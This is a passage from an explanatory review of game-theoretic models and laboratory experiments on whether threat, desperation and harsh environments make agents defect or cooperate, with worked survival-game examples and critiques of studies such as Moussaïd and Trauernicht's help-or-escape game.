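Desperate agents also change the behaviour of agents who are not desperate. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2023) adds violence to the model. Agents can now exploit, be violent or be submissive. A violent agent fights back when another agent tries to rob it, and everyone knows this, so exploiters who can choose between several targets pick submissive ones first. A coin toss decides each fight, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its fitness.

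Agents below the threshold still exploited others in almost all conditions, however violent those others were. Being violent therefore protected an agent by diverting thieves to somebody else, and hardly reduced theft overall. De Courson and colleagues compare this violence to a bicycle lock. An owner can probably manage without a lock if no other bicycle has one, but nobody wants to own the only unlocked bicycle.

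When few agents are violent, the many submissive agents are each robbed rarely, and most do not find it worth risking a fight. When nearly all are violent, the few submissive agents suffer all the robberies and soon become violent too. In the simulations, when about 3 per cent of agents were below the desperation threshold, everyone else became violent. If the share of desperate agents then fell, the population still stayed violent for a long time. Two equally poor neighbourhoods could therefore have very different levels of violence because one used to be poorer.

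De Courson and colleagues have shown that desperation and a reputation for toughness could together produce the patterns that criminologists observe, but they have not shown that this happens. Researchers can test their model's prediction that a person's own poverty predicts theft better than neighbourhood poverty does, while neighbourhood poverty is the better predictor of violence. If the prediction is right, much of the harm in a threatened community comes from people whose own needs are met, which fits poorly with a hierarchy of needs.

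### Fear of the other side

People may attack to protect themselves even if none of them is a thief, as long as enough of them believe that others will attack. Hobbes saw this when he called anticipation the most reasonable defence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined a more precise version, in which a small initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect as each side fears what the other side fears. He asked whether this could happen to two rational players who both understood their situation, or whether it required an error of reasoning. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and it became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition).

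The basic problem is a stag hunt with doubt about the other player. Suppose two households each have a store of flour and could raid the other's store at night. The payoffs to one household are:

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 3 | 1 |

Each household prefers peace to a successful raid, because raiding is dangerous and ends a useful friendship. But if the other household is going to attack, attacking is better than holding back. Let *f* be a household's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. Its average payoff is 4(1 − *f*) if it holds back and 3(1 − *f*) + *f* if it attacks, so attacking is better when *f* is above one half.

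Threat can raise *f* to that point, for instance if the household hears that the neighbours have run out of food. It can also lower the point at which attacking becomes better. If losing the store would mean starvation, a raid on the sleeping household leaves it with −4 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4 − 8*f* and attacking is worth 3 − 2*f*, so the household should attack when *f* is above one sixth. Greater vulnerability can therefore lead a household to attack even when *f* has not changed.

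These two effects can produce Schelling's multiplier. In a hypothetical valley, 15 per cent of households raid whatever happens, 35 per cent are vulnerable and attack if the risk of being attacked is above one sixth, and the other 50 per cent attack if it is above one half. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which kind of household lives next door. Habitual raiders alone pose a risk of 15 per cent, which is below one sixth, so the other households can all hold back. If habitual raiders increase to 20 per cent and the least vulnerable group shrinks to 45 per cent, the vulnerable households attack, which raises the risk to 55 per cent, and then the rest attack too. An increase of five percentage points in habitual raiders is therefore enough to turn a mostly peaceful valley into one where every household attacks, even though all of them reason correctly.

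Political scientists call a related problem the security dilemma: steps one side takes to defend itself make the other side less safe. A household that buys a gun to guard its flour can also use it on a raid. Its neighbours can't tell why it bought the gun, so they raise their estimate of *f* and buy guns themselves, which seems to confirm the first household's fears.

The danger comes from the advantage of striking first. Suppose each household hides part of its flour, so that a household raided in its sleep keeps 1 unit, the same as if both attacked. Holding back is then worth 4 − 3*f* and attacking is worth 3 − 2*f*, so holding back is better unless an attack is certain. Credible reassurance would also help, because it lowers *f*. Both remedies are less useful if raiding a peaceful neighbour yields 5 instead of 3, because a household then gains by raiding even if it is certain that its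 neighbour is peaceful. If a household also does better when both attack than when it is raided in its sleep, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

An agent that attacks out of fear would have preferred peace if it had trusted its neighbour, and its motive could be to protect its children. An observer would still count the attack as evidence that threat makes agents selfish, because it harms others to protect the attacker. To separate fear from greed, a researcher would have to change what people believe about the other side while keeping the gains from attacking the same.

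### Putting survival first

All the agents so far would accept some risk of death for a large enough reward. Even De Courson and Nettle's agents lose only a finite amount of fitness below the threshold. A stricter idea is that survival comes before any other reward, however large. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares its options by their chance of survival and considers food, money or friendship only to break a tie, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words with the same first letter.

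Read strictly, Maslow's pyramid is a lexicographic ordering of needs, in which any gain in a more basic need outweighs any gain in a less basic one. Maslow's own theory was not this strict. Few people can have such preferences in everyday life, since someone who always put survival first would never cross a busy road to buy nicer bread.

Decision theorists have nevertheless found the idea useful for ruinous risks. *Continuation–Performance Decomposition* (2026) traces it to A. D. Roy's safety-first rule of 1952, under which an investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest chance of falling below a disaster level. Under Roy's rule, De Courson and Nettle's agent at −3 should exploit, because foraging alone and cooperating both leave it below zero for certain, while exploiting leaves it there one time in three. The size of the punishment makes no difference. But an agent at 4, above the threshold,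 that follows the same rule for its next step should not exploit, because foraging alone keeps it safe and a failed theft would take it to −6.

The general result is simple. Let *s*(C) be an agent's chance of surviving if it cooperates, and *s*(D) its chance if it defects, given what it expects others to do. An agent that puts its own survival first

- defects if *s*(D) is greater than *s*(C);
- cooperates if *s*(C) is greater than *s*(D);
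- turns to its other preferences if the two are equal.

Putting survival first implies defection only when defecting raises the agent's own chance of survival. If defecting and cooperating give the same chance, a materially self-interested agent may still defect to get more food, but its concern for survival is not the reason. If two families must both work on a flood wall to keep it standing, a survival-first family will work on it even if it dislikes the other family and would rather rest.

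Whether a threatened agent should defect can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose stealing flour raises a household's chance of surviving this winter from 60 to 75 per cent, but its neighbours will then refuse to help it next winter. Its chance of surviving next winter is 90 per cent with their help and 50 per cent without it. The household should steal if it considers only this winter, but not if it considers both, because stealing lowers its chance of surviving both winters from 54 to 37.5 per cent.

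When each agent correctly puts its own survival first, all of them may be more likely to die than if they had cooperated. Suppose two agents each have a 90 per cent chance of surviving if both cooperate and a 60 per cent chance if both defect. If only one defects, it has a 95 per cent chance and the cooperator has a 50 per cent chance. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up at 60 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma with survival as the payoff, and the prediction that threat makes agents defect is most secure in this case.

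Lexicographic preferences also cause technical problems. *Negative results in the theory of games with lexicographic utilities* describes games in which players with such preferences have equilibria, but none that meets the stricter tests game theorists use to rule out unreasonable plans. A modeller can avoid some of these problems by treating survival as a limit on players' choices. In *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games* (2022), players never use a strategy that might bankrupt them, and their payoff is otherwise their long-run average gain. Such players refuse gambles that could ruin them, but the limit gives them no reason to harm anyone.

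### Games of survival and ruin

Mathematicians studied survival as the object of a game well before De Courson and Nettle. *On Games of Survival* (Milnor and Shapley, 1956) describes two gamblers who keep playing the same game for money until one has none left. Whatever one gambler wins the other loses, so their combined fortune *R* never changes, and the winner ends up with all of it.

Milnor and Shapley looked for a function *v*(*r*) that gives the first gambler's chance of winning with a fortune of *r* when both play as well as possible. This chance must equal the value of a single round whose prizes are the chances of winning from the fortunes it could lead to. In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and one player wins a coin from the other if they match and loses one if they don't. Both should choose at random, so *v*(*r*) is the average of *v*(*r* − 1) and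 *v*(*r* + 1), and the solution is *r*/*R*, the first gambler's share of all the coins. A gambler with 3 of the 10 coins has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, and each extra coin adds 10 percentage points to that chance.

Sørensen notes in *Repeated zero-sum games with budget* that the strategy with the best average result in one round may not be the best for surviving a game that continues until somebody runs out of money, and that the best strategy in the longer game may change as the player wins or loses.

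Surviving in these games does not always require ruining the opponent. An earlier RAND paper, *Games of Survival*, contains a proof that the two motives are equivalent when each player has two choices in a zero-sum game, but Milnor and Shapley found that this does not hold in general. If some choices move no money, both gamblers may be able to play defensively for ever without either being ruined. Saving oneself and destroying one's opponent are then "somewhat different objectives", and the best strategy can depend on how much the players value an outcome in which both survive.

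Milnor and Shapley gave the first gambler a payoff of *Q*, between 0 and 1, if both survived, and gave the second 1 − *Q*. The payoffs therefore always add up to 1, which makes the game one of pure conflict. But if each gambler cared only about staying solvent, both would count joint survival as 1. Two gamblers with five coins each would then have a 50 per cent chance of survival if they kept playing matching pennies and a 100 per cent chance if they stopped. Even a gambler with nine of the ten coins would prefer to stop. In this game, a gambler who only wants to survive has no reason to ruin an opponent he can trust to leave him alone.

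Later work studied the danger of ruin in other kinds of conflict. Rubinstein and Rosenthal (1984), in *Repeated two-player games with ruin*, brought it into the study of repeated games. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Three-Gambler Ruin Game* (2024) proves that when three gamblers choose whom to play against, the game always has at least one equilibrium in which each gambler follows a fixed rule without randomising. With a third player, a threatened gambler can avoid one opponent by turning on another, much as thieves in the violence model switch from violent targets to submissive ones.

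In all of these games the danger comes from the other players. When the danger comes from cold, hunger or predators, an agent may need its partner alive. *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game* describes models in which self-sacrificing cooperation can be strongly favoured because lone individuals have poor prospects.

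## Mathematical models in which threat makes agents cooperate

An agent that cares only about its own survival may still protect a partner if it will need that partner later. The idea goes back at least to Peter Kropotkin, who watched animals living in harsh conditions and concluded in 1902 that evolution makes mutual aid inevitable. Biologists and economists have since built models in which a harsher environment often makes agents cooperate more, even though these agents are as selfish as the ones that rob and attack each other in the models of defection.

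### The value of a living partner

Two guards share a camp that predators attack every night, and each can defend the camp or shirk. This is a survival game, a game whose payoff is the probability of staying alive. In this invented example, a guard's chance of surviving one night is:

| | Partner defends | Partner shirks | Partner is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defend** | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Shirk** | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

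If the danger lasts one night, the guards are in a prisoner's dilemma. Shirking adds 0.05 to a guard's chance of survival whatever the other does, but both are safer if they both defend than if they both shirk.

Now suppose the danger lasts two nights, each guard does the same thing on both, and each lives or dies independently of the other. A guard who defends beside a defender has a 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 chance of starting the second night with a living partner and a 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 chance of starting it alone. The guard's chance of surviving both nights is therefore 0.81 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.50 = 0.774. A guard who shirks beside a defender is more likely to survive the first night, but has only a 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 chance of starting the second with a living partner and a 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 chance of starting it alone. The shirker's chance of surviving both nights is 0.665 × 0.95 + 0.285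 × 0.50 = 0.77425, so shirking is still very slightly better.

The same calculation for longer dangers gives:

| Nights | Defend beside a defender | Shirk beside a defender | Defend beside a shirker | Shirk beside a shirker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.483 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.330 | 0.337 |
| 4 | 0.537 | 0.425 | 0.224 | 0.213 |

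Over three nights the guards are in a stag hunt, and each should do what the other does. Over four nights they are in a harmony game, in which defending is better whatever the other guard does. The guards are now in much greater danger than on a single night, and a purely selfish guard should defend.

In repeated games, by contrast, a high risk of death undermines cooperation by shrinking the shadow of the future, the weight that later rounds carry in a present decision. The results differ because players in the repeated game die at the same rate whatever they do, whereas a guard who shirks makes the partner's death more likely and is worse off without the partner. The guards can therefore cooperate without memory or any way of punishing each other.

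*The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game* describes how this kind of model developed. Eshel and Weinshall (1988) studied partnerships of uncertain length whose payoffs changed from round to round, so that some rounds were prisoner's dilemmas and others were harmony games. Wakeley and Nowak (2019) fixed the length and the payoffs, and compared agents who always cooperate with agents who always defect, as in the guards' example. They found that a long series of prisoner's dilemmas can be a harmony game overall if lone individuals have poor prospects. But if lone individuals do well enough, constant defection can win even though cooperating is better in every round.

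### Shirking on the last night

Real guards could defend for most of the week and shirk at the end. Each guard does better by shirking on the last night because neither will need the other again. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round leads players to defect in every round, but it doesn't lead the guards to shirk every night.

To see why, let *V* be a guard's chance of surviving all the remaining nights if the partner lives through tonight, and *L* the chance if the partner dies. If the guard survives tonight with probability *p* and the partner with probability *q*, the guard's overall chance is

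*p*[*qV* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

Shirking beside a defender raises *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers *q* from 0.90 to 0.70. Defending gives the higher total when *V* is more than about 1.34 times *L*, which means a living partner has to improve the guard's later prospects by a little over a third.

On the night before the last, both guards know they will shirk the next night, so *V* is 0.75. *L* is 0.50, so the ratio is 1.5. That is high enough to justify defending, even beside a partner who shirks that night, which takes a ratio of about 1.49. One night earlier, the ratio is 2.6. Each guard should therefore defend every night except the last. Shirking on the last night still lowers each guard's chance of surviving all three nights from 0.649 to 0.551.

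The result depends heavily on how dangerous it is to be alone. Under the formulas in *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, if a lone guard's chance of surviving the night rose from 0.50 to above about 0.70, the only stable plan would be to shirk every night. The paper also estimates how common each outcome is, using a million randomly chosen sets of survival chances. Extra defection was always advantageous in about 67 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas when the chances could take any value. The figure was 23 per cent when each round was fairly safe, with a survival chance above 0.9 with a partner and above 0.7 alone. These percentages come from randomly chosen numbers, and nobody knows how often each kind of dilemma occurs in nature.

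Even where cooperation is possible, partners can cooperate less than would be good for them. In one 20-round game in the paper, it is stable for both players to defect in any number of final rounds from 4 to 15. Two players who both expect 15 will each defect 15 times, though both would be more likely to survive if they agreed on 4. The players also cannot leave each other, so a player who would do better alone can only defect and wait for the partner to die.

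### When one contribution is not enough

A danger can also encourage cooperation by making each person's help more critical. Biologists call this the common-enemy effect, and the enemy can be a predator or the weather. In *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, De Jaegher (2019) shows that danger can also discourage cooperation, which is called the deterrence effect, and that inequality between partners can change which effect occurs.

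Suppose two households can each build half of a flood wall, and the finished wall is worth 10 to each household. In a mild flood, half a wall gives half the protection, so the first household's work adds 5 for each and the second's adds another 5. In a severe flood, half a wall gives little protection, so the first household's work adds only 2 for each and the second's adds 8.

The common-enemy effect appears when the work costs each household 6. In a mild flood neither will build, because building gains a household only 5. In a severe flood, a household whose neighbour is building gains 8 by joining in, so it is stable for both to build. The deterrence effect appears when the work costs only 4. Both households then build in a mild flood, whatever the other does. In a severe flood, a household that expects its neighbour to stay at home gains only 2 by building, so it may stay at home too.

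In both severe floods, the households face a stag hunt, in which they may build together or not at all. The common enemy makes cooperation possible, but the households still have to trust each other. Deterrence could help explain why some surveys link adversity to less collective action.

Now suppose the households are unequal, and one owns so much low-lying land that it gets 90 per cent of the total benefit. De Jaegher calls this household strong because it gains more by contributing. The outcomes are:

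| Households and cost of work | Mild flood | Severe flood |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, cost 6 | Neither builds | Both or neither |
| Equal, cost 4 | Both build | Both or neither |
| Unequal, cost 6 | Strong household builds alone | Neither builds |
| Unequal, cost 1.5 | Strong household builds alone | Both build |

In the mild flood, half a wall is worth 9 to the strong household, so it is willing to build alone when the effort required is 6. The weak household would gain only 1 by helping. In the severe flood, half a wall is worth only 3.6 to the strong household, so it gives up. If the effort required is 1.5, the strong household still builds in the severe flood, and the weak household joins in because its own work is now worth 1.6.

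Among equals, severe danger encourages cooperation when helping requires a large sacrifice and can discourage it when helping requires a small one. Among very unequal partners, the pattern is reversed. De Jaegher found the same reversal in a version in which two players guard opposite sides of a territory and adversity is the number of random attacks. An undefended side escapes half the time when there is one attack but only one time in 16 when there are four, so neglecting it is much more likely to matter when there are more attacks.

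These predictions are hard to test because a researcher would have to know whether the cost of helping is high or low compared with the benefit, and De Jaegher admits that this cost is difficult to measure in nature. A harsher environment may also raise the cost while making each contribution more critical. A larger prey animal, for example, takes more hunters to bring down and is more dangerous to each of them.

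### A stag hunt in a harsh environment

Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021), in *Dying to cooperate*, combined a simulation, a set of equations and an experiment with people. The simulation begins with 100 stag hunters and 100 hare hunters wandering over a grid. Each hunter starts with 20 units of energy and loses some at every step, and the modellers make the environment harsher by speeding up the loss. Hunters never change prey, and their offspring inherit their preference. A hare hunter can catch a hare alone, but it takes two stag hunters to catch a stag, which gives each of them between one and five times as much energy as a hare.

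A stag hunter that meets a hare hunter follows it and cannot catch anything until the hare hunter finds a hare or one of them dies. In mild environments, where the energy loss was between 0.02 and 0.06 per step, these useless partnerships gave hare hunters the advantage. Stag hunters did better as the loss rose and the stag became more valuable. At a loss of 0.10, only stag hunters survived. A hare no longer provided enough energy to live on, and as hare hunters died out, stag hunters wasted less time following them.

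Ibbotson and colleagues then let stag hunters ask a potential partner what it was hunting, and leave if the answer was hares. Neither stag hunters nor hare hunters now had an overall advantage in mild environments. Stag hunters won in harsh ones, and some survived even at the highest loss, 0.12. Potential partners had to answer honestly. Real hunters could lie, but they would have less reason to in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, since misleading a willing partner gains them nothing.

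The equations gave similar results, with stag hunters doing better in harsh environments and hare hunters in mild ones. They also showed that hare hunters always win unless a stag is large enough to keep a hunter well fed for much longer than a hare does.

In the experiment, 132 British undergraduates each controlled an on-screen hunter in six short games, and could switch between hunting stags and hares at any time. A bar showed how much energy they had left. Players were more likely to switch from hares to stags when the bar was low, especially in harsh games. Each extra unit of energy lowered the odds that a switch was towards stags by about 6 per cent in mild games and 17 per cent in harsh ones. Harshness on its own made very little difference.

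Ibbotson and colleagues interpret this as people turning to collaboration when starvation is near, but the players may have been gambling. According to the instructions, a hare gave 100 calories for certain and a stag gave a 50 per cent chance of 200, so the stag was riskier but yielded the same on average. A player about to starve might need more than 100 calories and choose the stag for that reason alone, like an agent below the desperation threshold. Ibbotson and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by adding a third animal that gave a lone hunter a 50 per cent chance of 200 calories. If hungry players chose it as often as the stag, the gamble would explain their choices better than a wish to collaborate.

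Choosing a hare also took nothing from anyone else, so the experiment does not test the selfishness claim.

### Sharing the risk

A harsh environment is often also unpredictable, and partners can protect each other from bad luck. Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007) argue in *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* that adversity makes an agent's food supply less certain, and that uncertainty increases cooperation.

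Andras and colleagues first prove that when harsh conditions make some food not worth collecting, a forager's income becomes less predictable, provided more than half of the food is still worth taking. Suppose patches of wild food contain 2, 6 or 10 units, equally often. In mild weather every patch is worth the walk, and the variance of the forager's finds, a measure of how widely they are spread, is 10.7. In bitter cold, walking to a patch with 2 units uses more energy than the food provides, so that patch is effectively empty. The useful finds are now 0, 6 or 10, and their variance is 16.9, although the patches haven't changed.

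In the second step, the researchers simulated populations of about 1,500 agents. Each agent had an inherited probability of cooperating and repeatedly met one of its ten nearest neighbours. Two cooperators shared a bonus, while an agent that competed against a cooperator took all of it. The researchers ran 20 populations at each of three levels of uncertainty. The surviving populations cooperated more when uncertainty was higher.

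Andras and colleagues have no mathematical explanation for the second result. They suggest that cooperating agents share risk, as people do when they buy insurance, and that only populations that share enough risk survive in an uncertain world. Family clusters may also have contributed. Siblings started close together, where their parent had last been, and then wandered at random, so cooperators often met relatives who also cooperated. If the agents had moved faster, these clusters would have broken up sooner. Agents may also have cooperated more because the bonus was zero more often in uncertain environments, which removed part of the temptation to compete.

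The benefit of insurance is easier to see in a simple example. Two farming households agree to give flour to whichever is in need. Each needs 10 sacks a year. A good harvest yields 15 and a failed one yields 6. A household with a good harvest can give away 4 sacks and still have 11, so one good harvest keeps both households alive. If *f* is the chance that a harvest fails, and the two harvests are independent, a household survives the year with probability 1 − *f* alone and 1 − *f*² under the agreement. The agreement raises its chance of survival by *f*(1 − *f*).

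| Chance of a failed harvest | Survival alone | Survival with gifts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 96% | 16 points |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 16 points |

The agreement becomes more valuable as conditions get worse, but only up to a point. When most harvests fail, a household in need will usually have a neighbour in need too. If one drought ruins both farms in the same year, the agreement helps neither household.

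A selfish household with a good harvest should still give its spare flour to a neighbour who would otherwise starve, for the same reason that a guard should defend. It doesn't need the extra sacks to survive this year, and if the neighbour starves, the household's chance of surviving each later year falls from 96 to 80 per cent (with a 20 per cent chance of harvest failure). This reasoning is weaker if flour keeps well, because five sacks in the cellar would cover the household's own next failure. Risk pooling should therefore help most with food that spoils, such as meat from a large animal.

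Giving according to need also protects people better than lending does. A household whose harvest fails two years in a row can ask for help twice. If its neighbour insisted on repayment first, the household would starve in the second year. But a household can hide its flour and claim to be in need, so the agreement works best when neighbours can see each other's stores.

### Environments that defectors cannot survive alone

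In another group of models, nobody decides to cooperate. A harsh environment kills defectors who have no cooperators to live off.

In *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation*, Szolnoki, Antonioni and colleagues (2014) place cooperators and defectors on a grid, where each plays a game with its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. An agent whose total reaches a survival threshold lives and can place an offspring on an empty site nearby, while an agent that falls short dies. Survival depends on an agent's own total rather than on how that total compares with its neighbours', so a defector gains nothing by merely outscoring a neighbouring cooperator.

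In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator might get 1 from each cooperating neighbour and lose 0.2 to each defector, while a defector gets 1.5 from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from other defectors. With four neighbours, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 4 and a defector surrounded by defectors scores 0. If the survival threshold is 2, a defector needs at least two cooperating neighbours to survive, so a group made up only of defectors will die.

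Cooperation was highest at intermediate thresholds. When the threshold was very low, both cooperators and defectors survived and spread more or less at random. When it was too high for even the luckiest agent, every agent died. In between, the environment was harsh enough to kill isolated defectors but not groups of cooperators.

On a crowded grid, defectors stayed in contact with cooperators and stopped them from spreading. When Szolnoki and colleagues surrounded the population with empty land, cooperators spread outwards and left the defectors behind. The defectors could not follow because they would have had nobody to exploit there.

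Cooperators were in more danger when agents interacted over longer distances. In one simulation, each agent had 40 neighbours, the threshold was 29, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector gained 2 and the cooperator lost 1. With every neighbouring site occupied, a cooperator needed at least 35 cooperating neighbours, while a defector needed only 15. On a full grid, the defectors multiplied until they eliminated the cooperators, and then died out themselves. When there was empty land, some cooperators at the edge escaped.

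A high threshold favours whichever combination of strategies produces the most in total. In a prisoner's dilemma like the one above, that is cooperation. Szolnoki and colleagues also tried games in which a cooperator and a defector together produce more than two cooperators do, and mixed groups won those games.

*Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) describes a different way that scarcity can protect cooperators. In its model, each agent has either one unit of resources or none. Defectors attack others at random to steal their unit, but they can lose their own in the attack, and a defector with nothing cannot attack. Cooperation here means only not stealing. When resources are plentiful, most defectors can attack, and they wipe out the cooperators. When resources are scarce, too few defectors can attack at any one time to do this, so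 the two types coexist. If attackers lose their unit in half of all attacks, coexistence begins when a defector with resources attacks about 7.6 times for each unit the environment supplies. Cooperators never take over the whole population, however scarce resources become.

De Courson and Nettle's model of desperation leads to the opposite conclusion because its poorest agents are the ones who steal. Which model fits a real case depends on whether the poor have the means to attack. Theft can take few resources, so a thief may steal more as he gets hungrier, but an army that has run out of food may be unable to march.

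Requejo and Camacho cite experiments with yeast and *E. coli* in which cooperative strains survived on small amounts of glucose, although simpler models had predicted that they would die out. A sudden shortage, however, can kill cooperators as well as defectors. In Szolnoki and colleagues' four-neighbour game, a cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours scores 1.6, and a defector with one cooperating neighbour scores 1.5. Both survive while the survival threshold is 1.5. If it suddenly rises to 2, both die, and their deaths lower the scores of the cooperators and defectors who depended on them. A population of cooperators alone would be barely affected. So although worsening conditions give cooperators an advantage, a sudden change can destroy a population that already contains many defectors.

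These results show which agents are left after a long period of hardship, and the agents never change their behaviour. The same is true of Ibbotson and colleagues' simulated hunters. A population could become more cooperative in this way over many generations even if every person became slightly more selfish when hungry. The models could explain why people might have evolved a tendency to help each other in hard times, but they don't show that this happened.

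### Partner or rival

The guards defend each other because a guard with a living partner has better prospects than a guard alone. Two people with enough food for only one are in the opposite position. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of surviving the winter if the other lives (*V* = 0.4 in the guards' formula) and an 80 per cent chance if the other dies (*L* = 0.8). Anything that lowers the other's chance of surviving tonight then raises one's own chance of surviving the winter, so a purely selfish person would harm the other even for no immediate gain.

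Interdependence is the degree to which one agent's survival depends on another's. Models that predict cooperation differ from those that predict defection largely in whether this interdependence is positive or negative. In Schelling's surprise-attack problem, a living neighbour is dangerous because it may strike first. De Courson and Nettle's thieves meet new strangers at every step, so they lose nothing if a victim is ruined. Two guards, or two households with separate harvests, would each lose a great deal if the other did not survive. Positive interdependence does not always produce cooperation. In the guards' example, defending is worth the risk only if a living partner improves a guard's prospects by more than a third.

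The same two households can move from one situation to the other, and the severity of the threat does not determine which one people are in. As long as either household might still have flour to spare, each has a reason to keep the other alive. If both harvests fail and they have to live on what is left in a shared barn, every sack one household eats leaves one fewer for the other.

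## Laboratory experiments with danger and stress

Unlike the agents in these models, people might care less about others when threatened. In a laboratory, researchers can frighten some people, leave others alone, and compare what each group gives up for someone else. They cannot ethically put anyone's life at risk, so participants have faced small fines, lost bonuses and electric shocks instead.

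### Cones in a bottle

In experiments published in 1951, Alexander Mintz asked why people in a burning theatre jam an exit they could all have used in turn. He gave each member of a group a string tied to a cone inside a large glass bottle. Only one cone at a time could pass through the neck, and water rose slowly from the bottom. When each person could earn a small reward for getting a cone out dry or pay a small fine for a wet one, many groups jammed the neck. When Mintz offered no money and asked people to cooperate, they took turns. Assistants who screamed and shouted to create excitement made little difference.

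Mintz concluded that jams come from the rewards people face rather than from contagious panic. As long as everybody waits, waiting is the best plan, but once a few people pull early, anyone who keeps waiting will probably get a wet cone. This resembles a stag hunt, and a person can start pulling without caring any less about the others. The comparison between groups with and without fines isn't perfect, because the groups without fines also had nothing to lose.

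Mintz's participants could take turns but could not rescue anyone. In *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma*, Moussaïd and Trauernicht (2016) designed a game in which participants could rescue others.

### A game of helping or escaping

A player begins with a 100 per cent chance of escaping, which falls steadily to zero. Eight other people each have a 10 per cent chance. The player can click a button to help one of them, which raises that person's chance to 60 per cent but takes a tenth of the available time, and so lowers the player's own chance by 10 percentage points. Any hesitation lowers it further. The player can leave at any moment, and the chances at that point determine who wins or loses money.

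Moussaïd and Trauernicht recruited 104 people in Berlin and gave each of them 14 euros to start with. The players' choices affected real people, because each participant also stood in for one of the eight in the previous player's session and received that person's gain or loss. Helpers got nothing in return, so a materially self-interested player would leave at once. Everyone played five rounds in a calm condition and later five in an emergency:

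| | Calm | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Catching a train with time to spare | Escaping from a station after an explosion |
| Time until the chance of escape is zero | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Result of escaping | Gain 1 euro | No change |
| Result of failing | No change | Lose 4 euros |
| Average number of people helped | 3.71 | 3.11 |
| Average chance of escape given up | 42.8% | 43.1% |
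| Part of this lost to thinking and clicking | 6 points | 12 points |

Players gave up about the same share of their own chance in both conditions, but they helped 16 per cent fewer people in the emergency. They took 1.8 seconds to think and click each round instead of 3.5, but each second reduced their chance by four times as much. Counting only the people helped would therefore wrongly suggest that danger made the players less generous.

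On average, players left when their own chance was about 57 per cent, close to the 60 per cent chance of the people they had helped. Moussaïd and Trauernicht infer that most players followed an egalitarian rule of thumb, helping until their own chance was no better than that of the people they helped. Leaving hesitation aside, a player who simply weighed gains and losses would help either all eight strangers or nobody, because the trade-off is the same for each stranger. Each rescue takes 10 points from the player and gives a stranger 50, so it is worthwhile only if she values a stranger's money at more than a fifth of her own.

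Stopping after three or four rescues fits the egalitarian rule better, but Moussaïd and Trauernicht never varied the 60 per cent chance that a stranger had with help. If help had raised that chance to 80 per cent, egalitarian players should have stopped after about two rescues, while players who simply thought 40 points was a decent sacrifice would have continued past that point.

The emergency may have affected some players differently from others. After the game, participants made six choices about dividing money with another person, a standard measure of social value orientation, the weight someone gives to other people's payoffs. By this measure, 77 players were prosocial and 26 were individualists. Prosocial players helped 4.31 people on average in the calm condition and 3.72 in the emergency, while individualists helped 1.99 and 1.35. Moussaïd and Trauernicht report that the emergency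 amplified existing tendencies, with 44 per cent of prosocial players giving up a larger share of their chance than before and 52 per cent of individualists giving up a smaller one.

Their measure of change could produce some of this pattern by itself. They divided each increase by the largest increase the player could have made, and each decrease by the largest possible decrease. A player who went from giving up 80 per cent to giving up 90 therefore scored +0.5, while one who went from 80 to 70 scored only −0.125. For players who started at 20 per cent, a 10-point decrease counted for more than a 10-point increase. Random changes would therefore look like amplification. The gap between the two groups in the number of people helped hardly changed, from 2.32 to 2.37. Players also made the six choices after the game, so their behaviour in the game may have influenced those choices.

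The emergency always came last, so players may have kept up a habit of helping that they formed in the calm rounds. The emergency also differed from the calm condition in its story, time limit and stakes. The switch from winning money to losing it probably mattered less, because people behaved the same way in the calm condition and in an intermediate one with a 30-second limit and a possible loss of 1 euro.

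### Helping as a shock approaches

*Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans* (Vieira and Olsson, 2022) used electric shocks as a physical threat. Forty-nine people lay in a brain scanner and watched what they believed was live video of another participant. The video was prerecorded, and the person in it worked for the researchers. A coloured circle on the screen showed whether that person was about to receive no shocks, one or two. The circle stood still for four seconds, then moved across the screen for four more before the shock came. Participants had to decide whether to help at one of two points, either while the circle was still and the danger was distant or just before the shock.

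If participants refused to help, the other person always received the shock and they did not. If they helped, there was about a 70 per cent chance that both would be shocked and a 30 per cent chance that neither would. When one shock was coming, helping spared the other person 0.3 shocks on average and gave the helper 0.7. Someone who cared equally about both people's pain should have refused, though participants may not have worked this out. Yet only 28 of the 49 refused at least once in every combination of shock level and timing.

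Vieira and her colleagues had published an earlier version of the experiment in 2020, with 98 participants. People helped more often when the shock was imminent than when it was distant, and their hearts beat faster. Vieira and Olsson did not replicate the difference in helping, as neither the timing nor the number of shocks reliably affected how often people helped. Twenty-seven participants helped mainly when the shock was imminent and 11 mainly when it was distant, but the researchers did not test whether chance could explain this difference.

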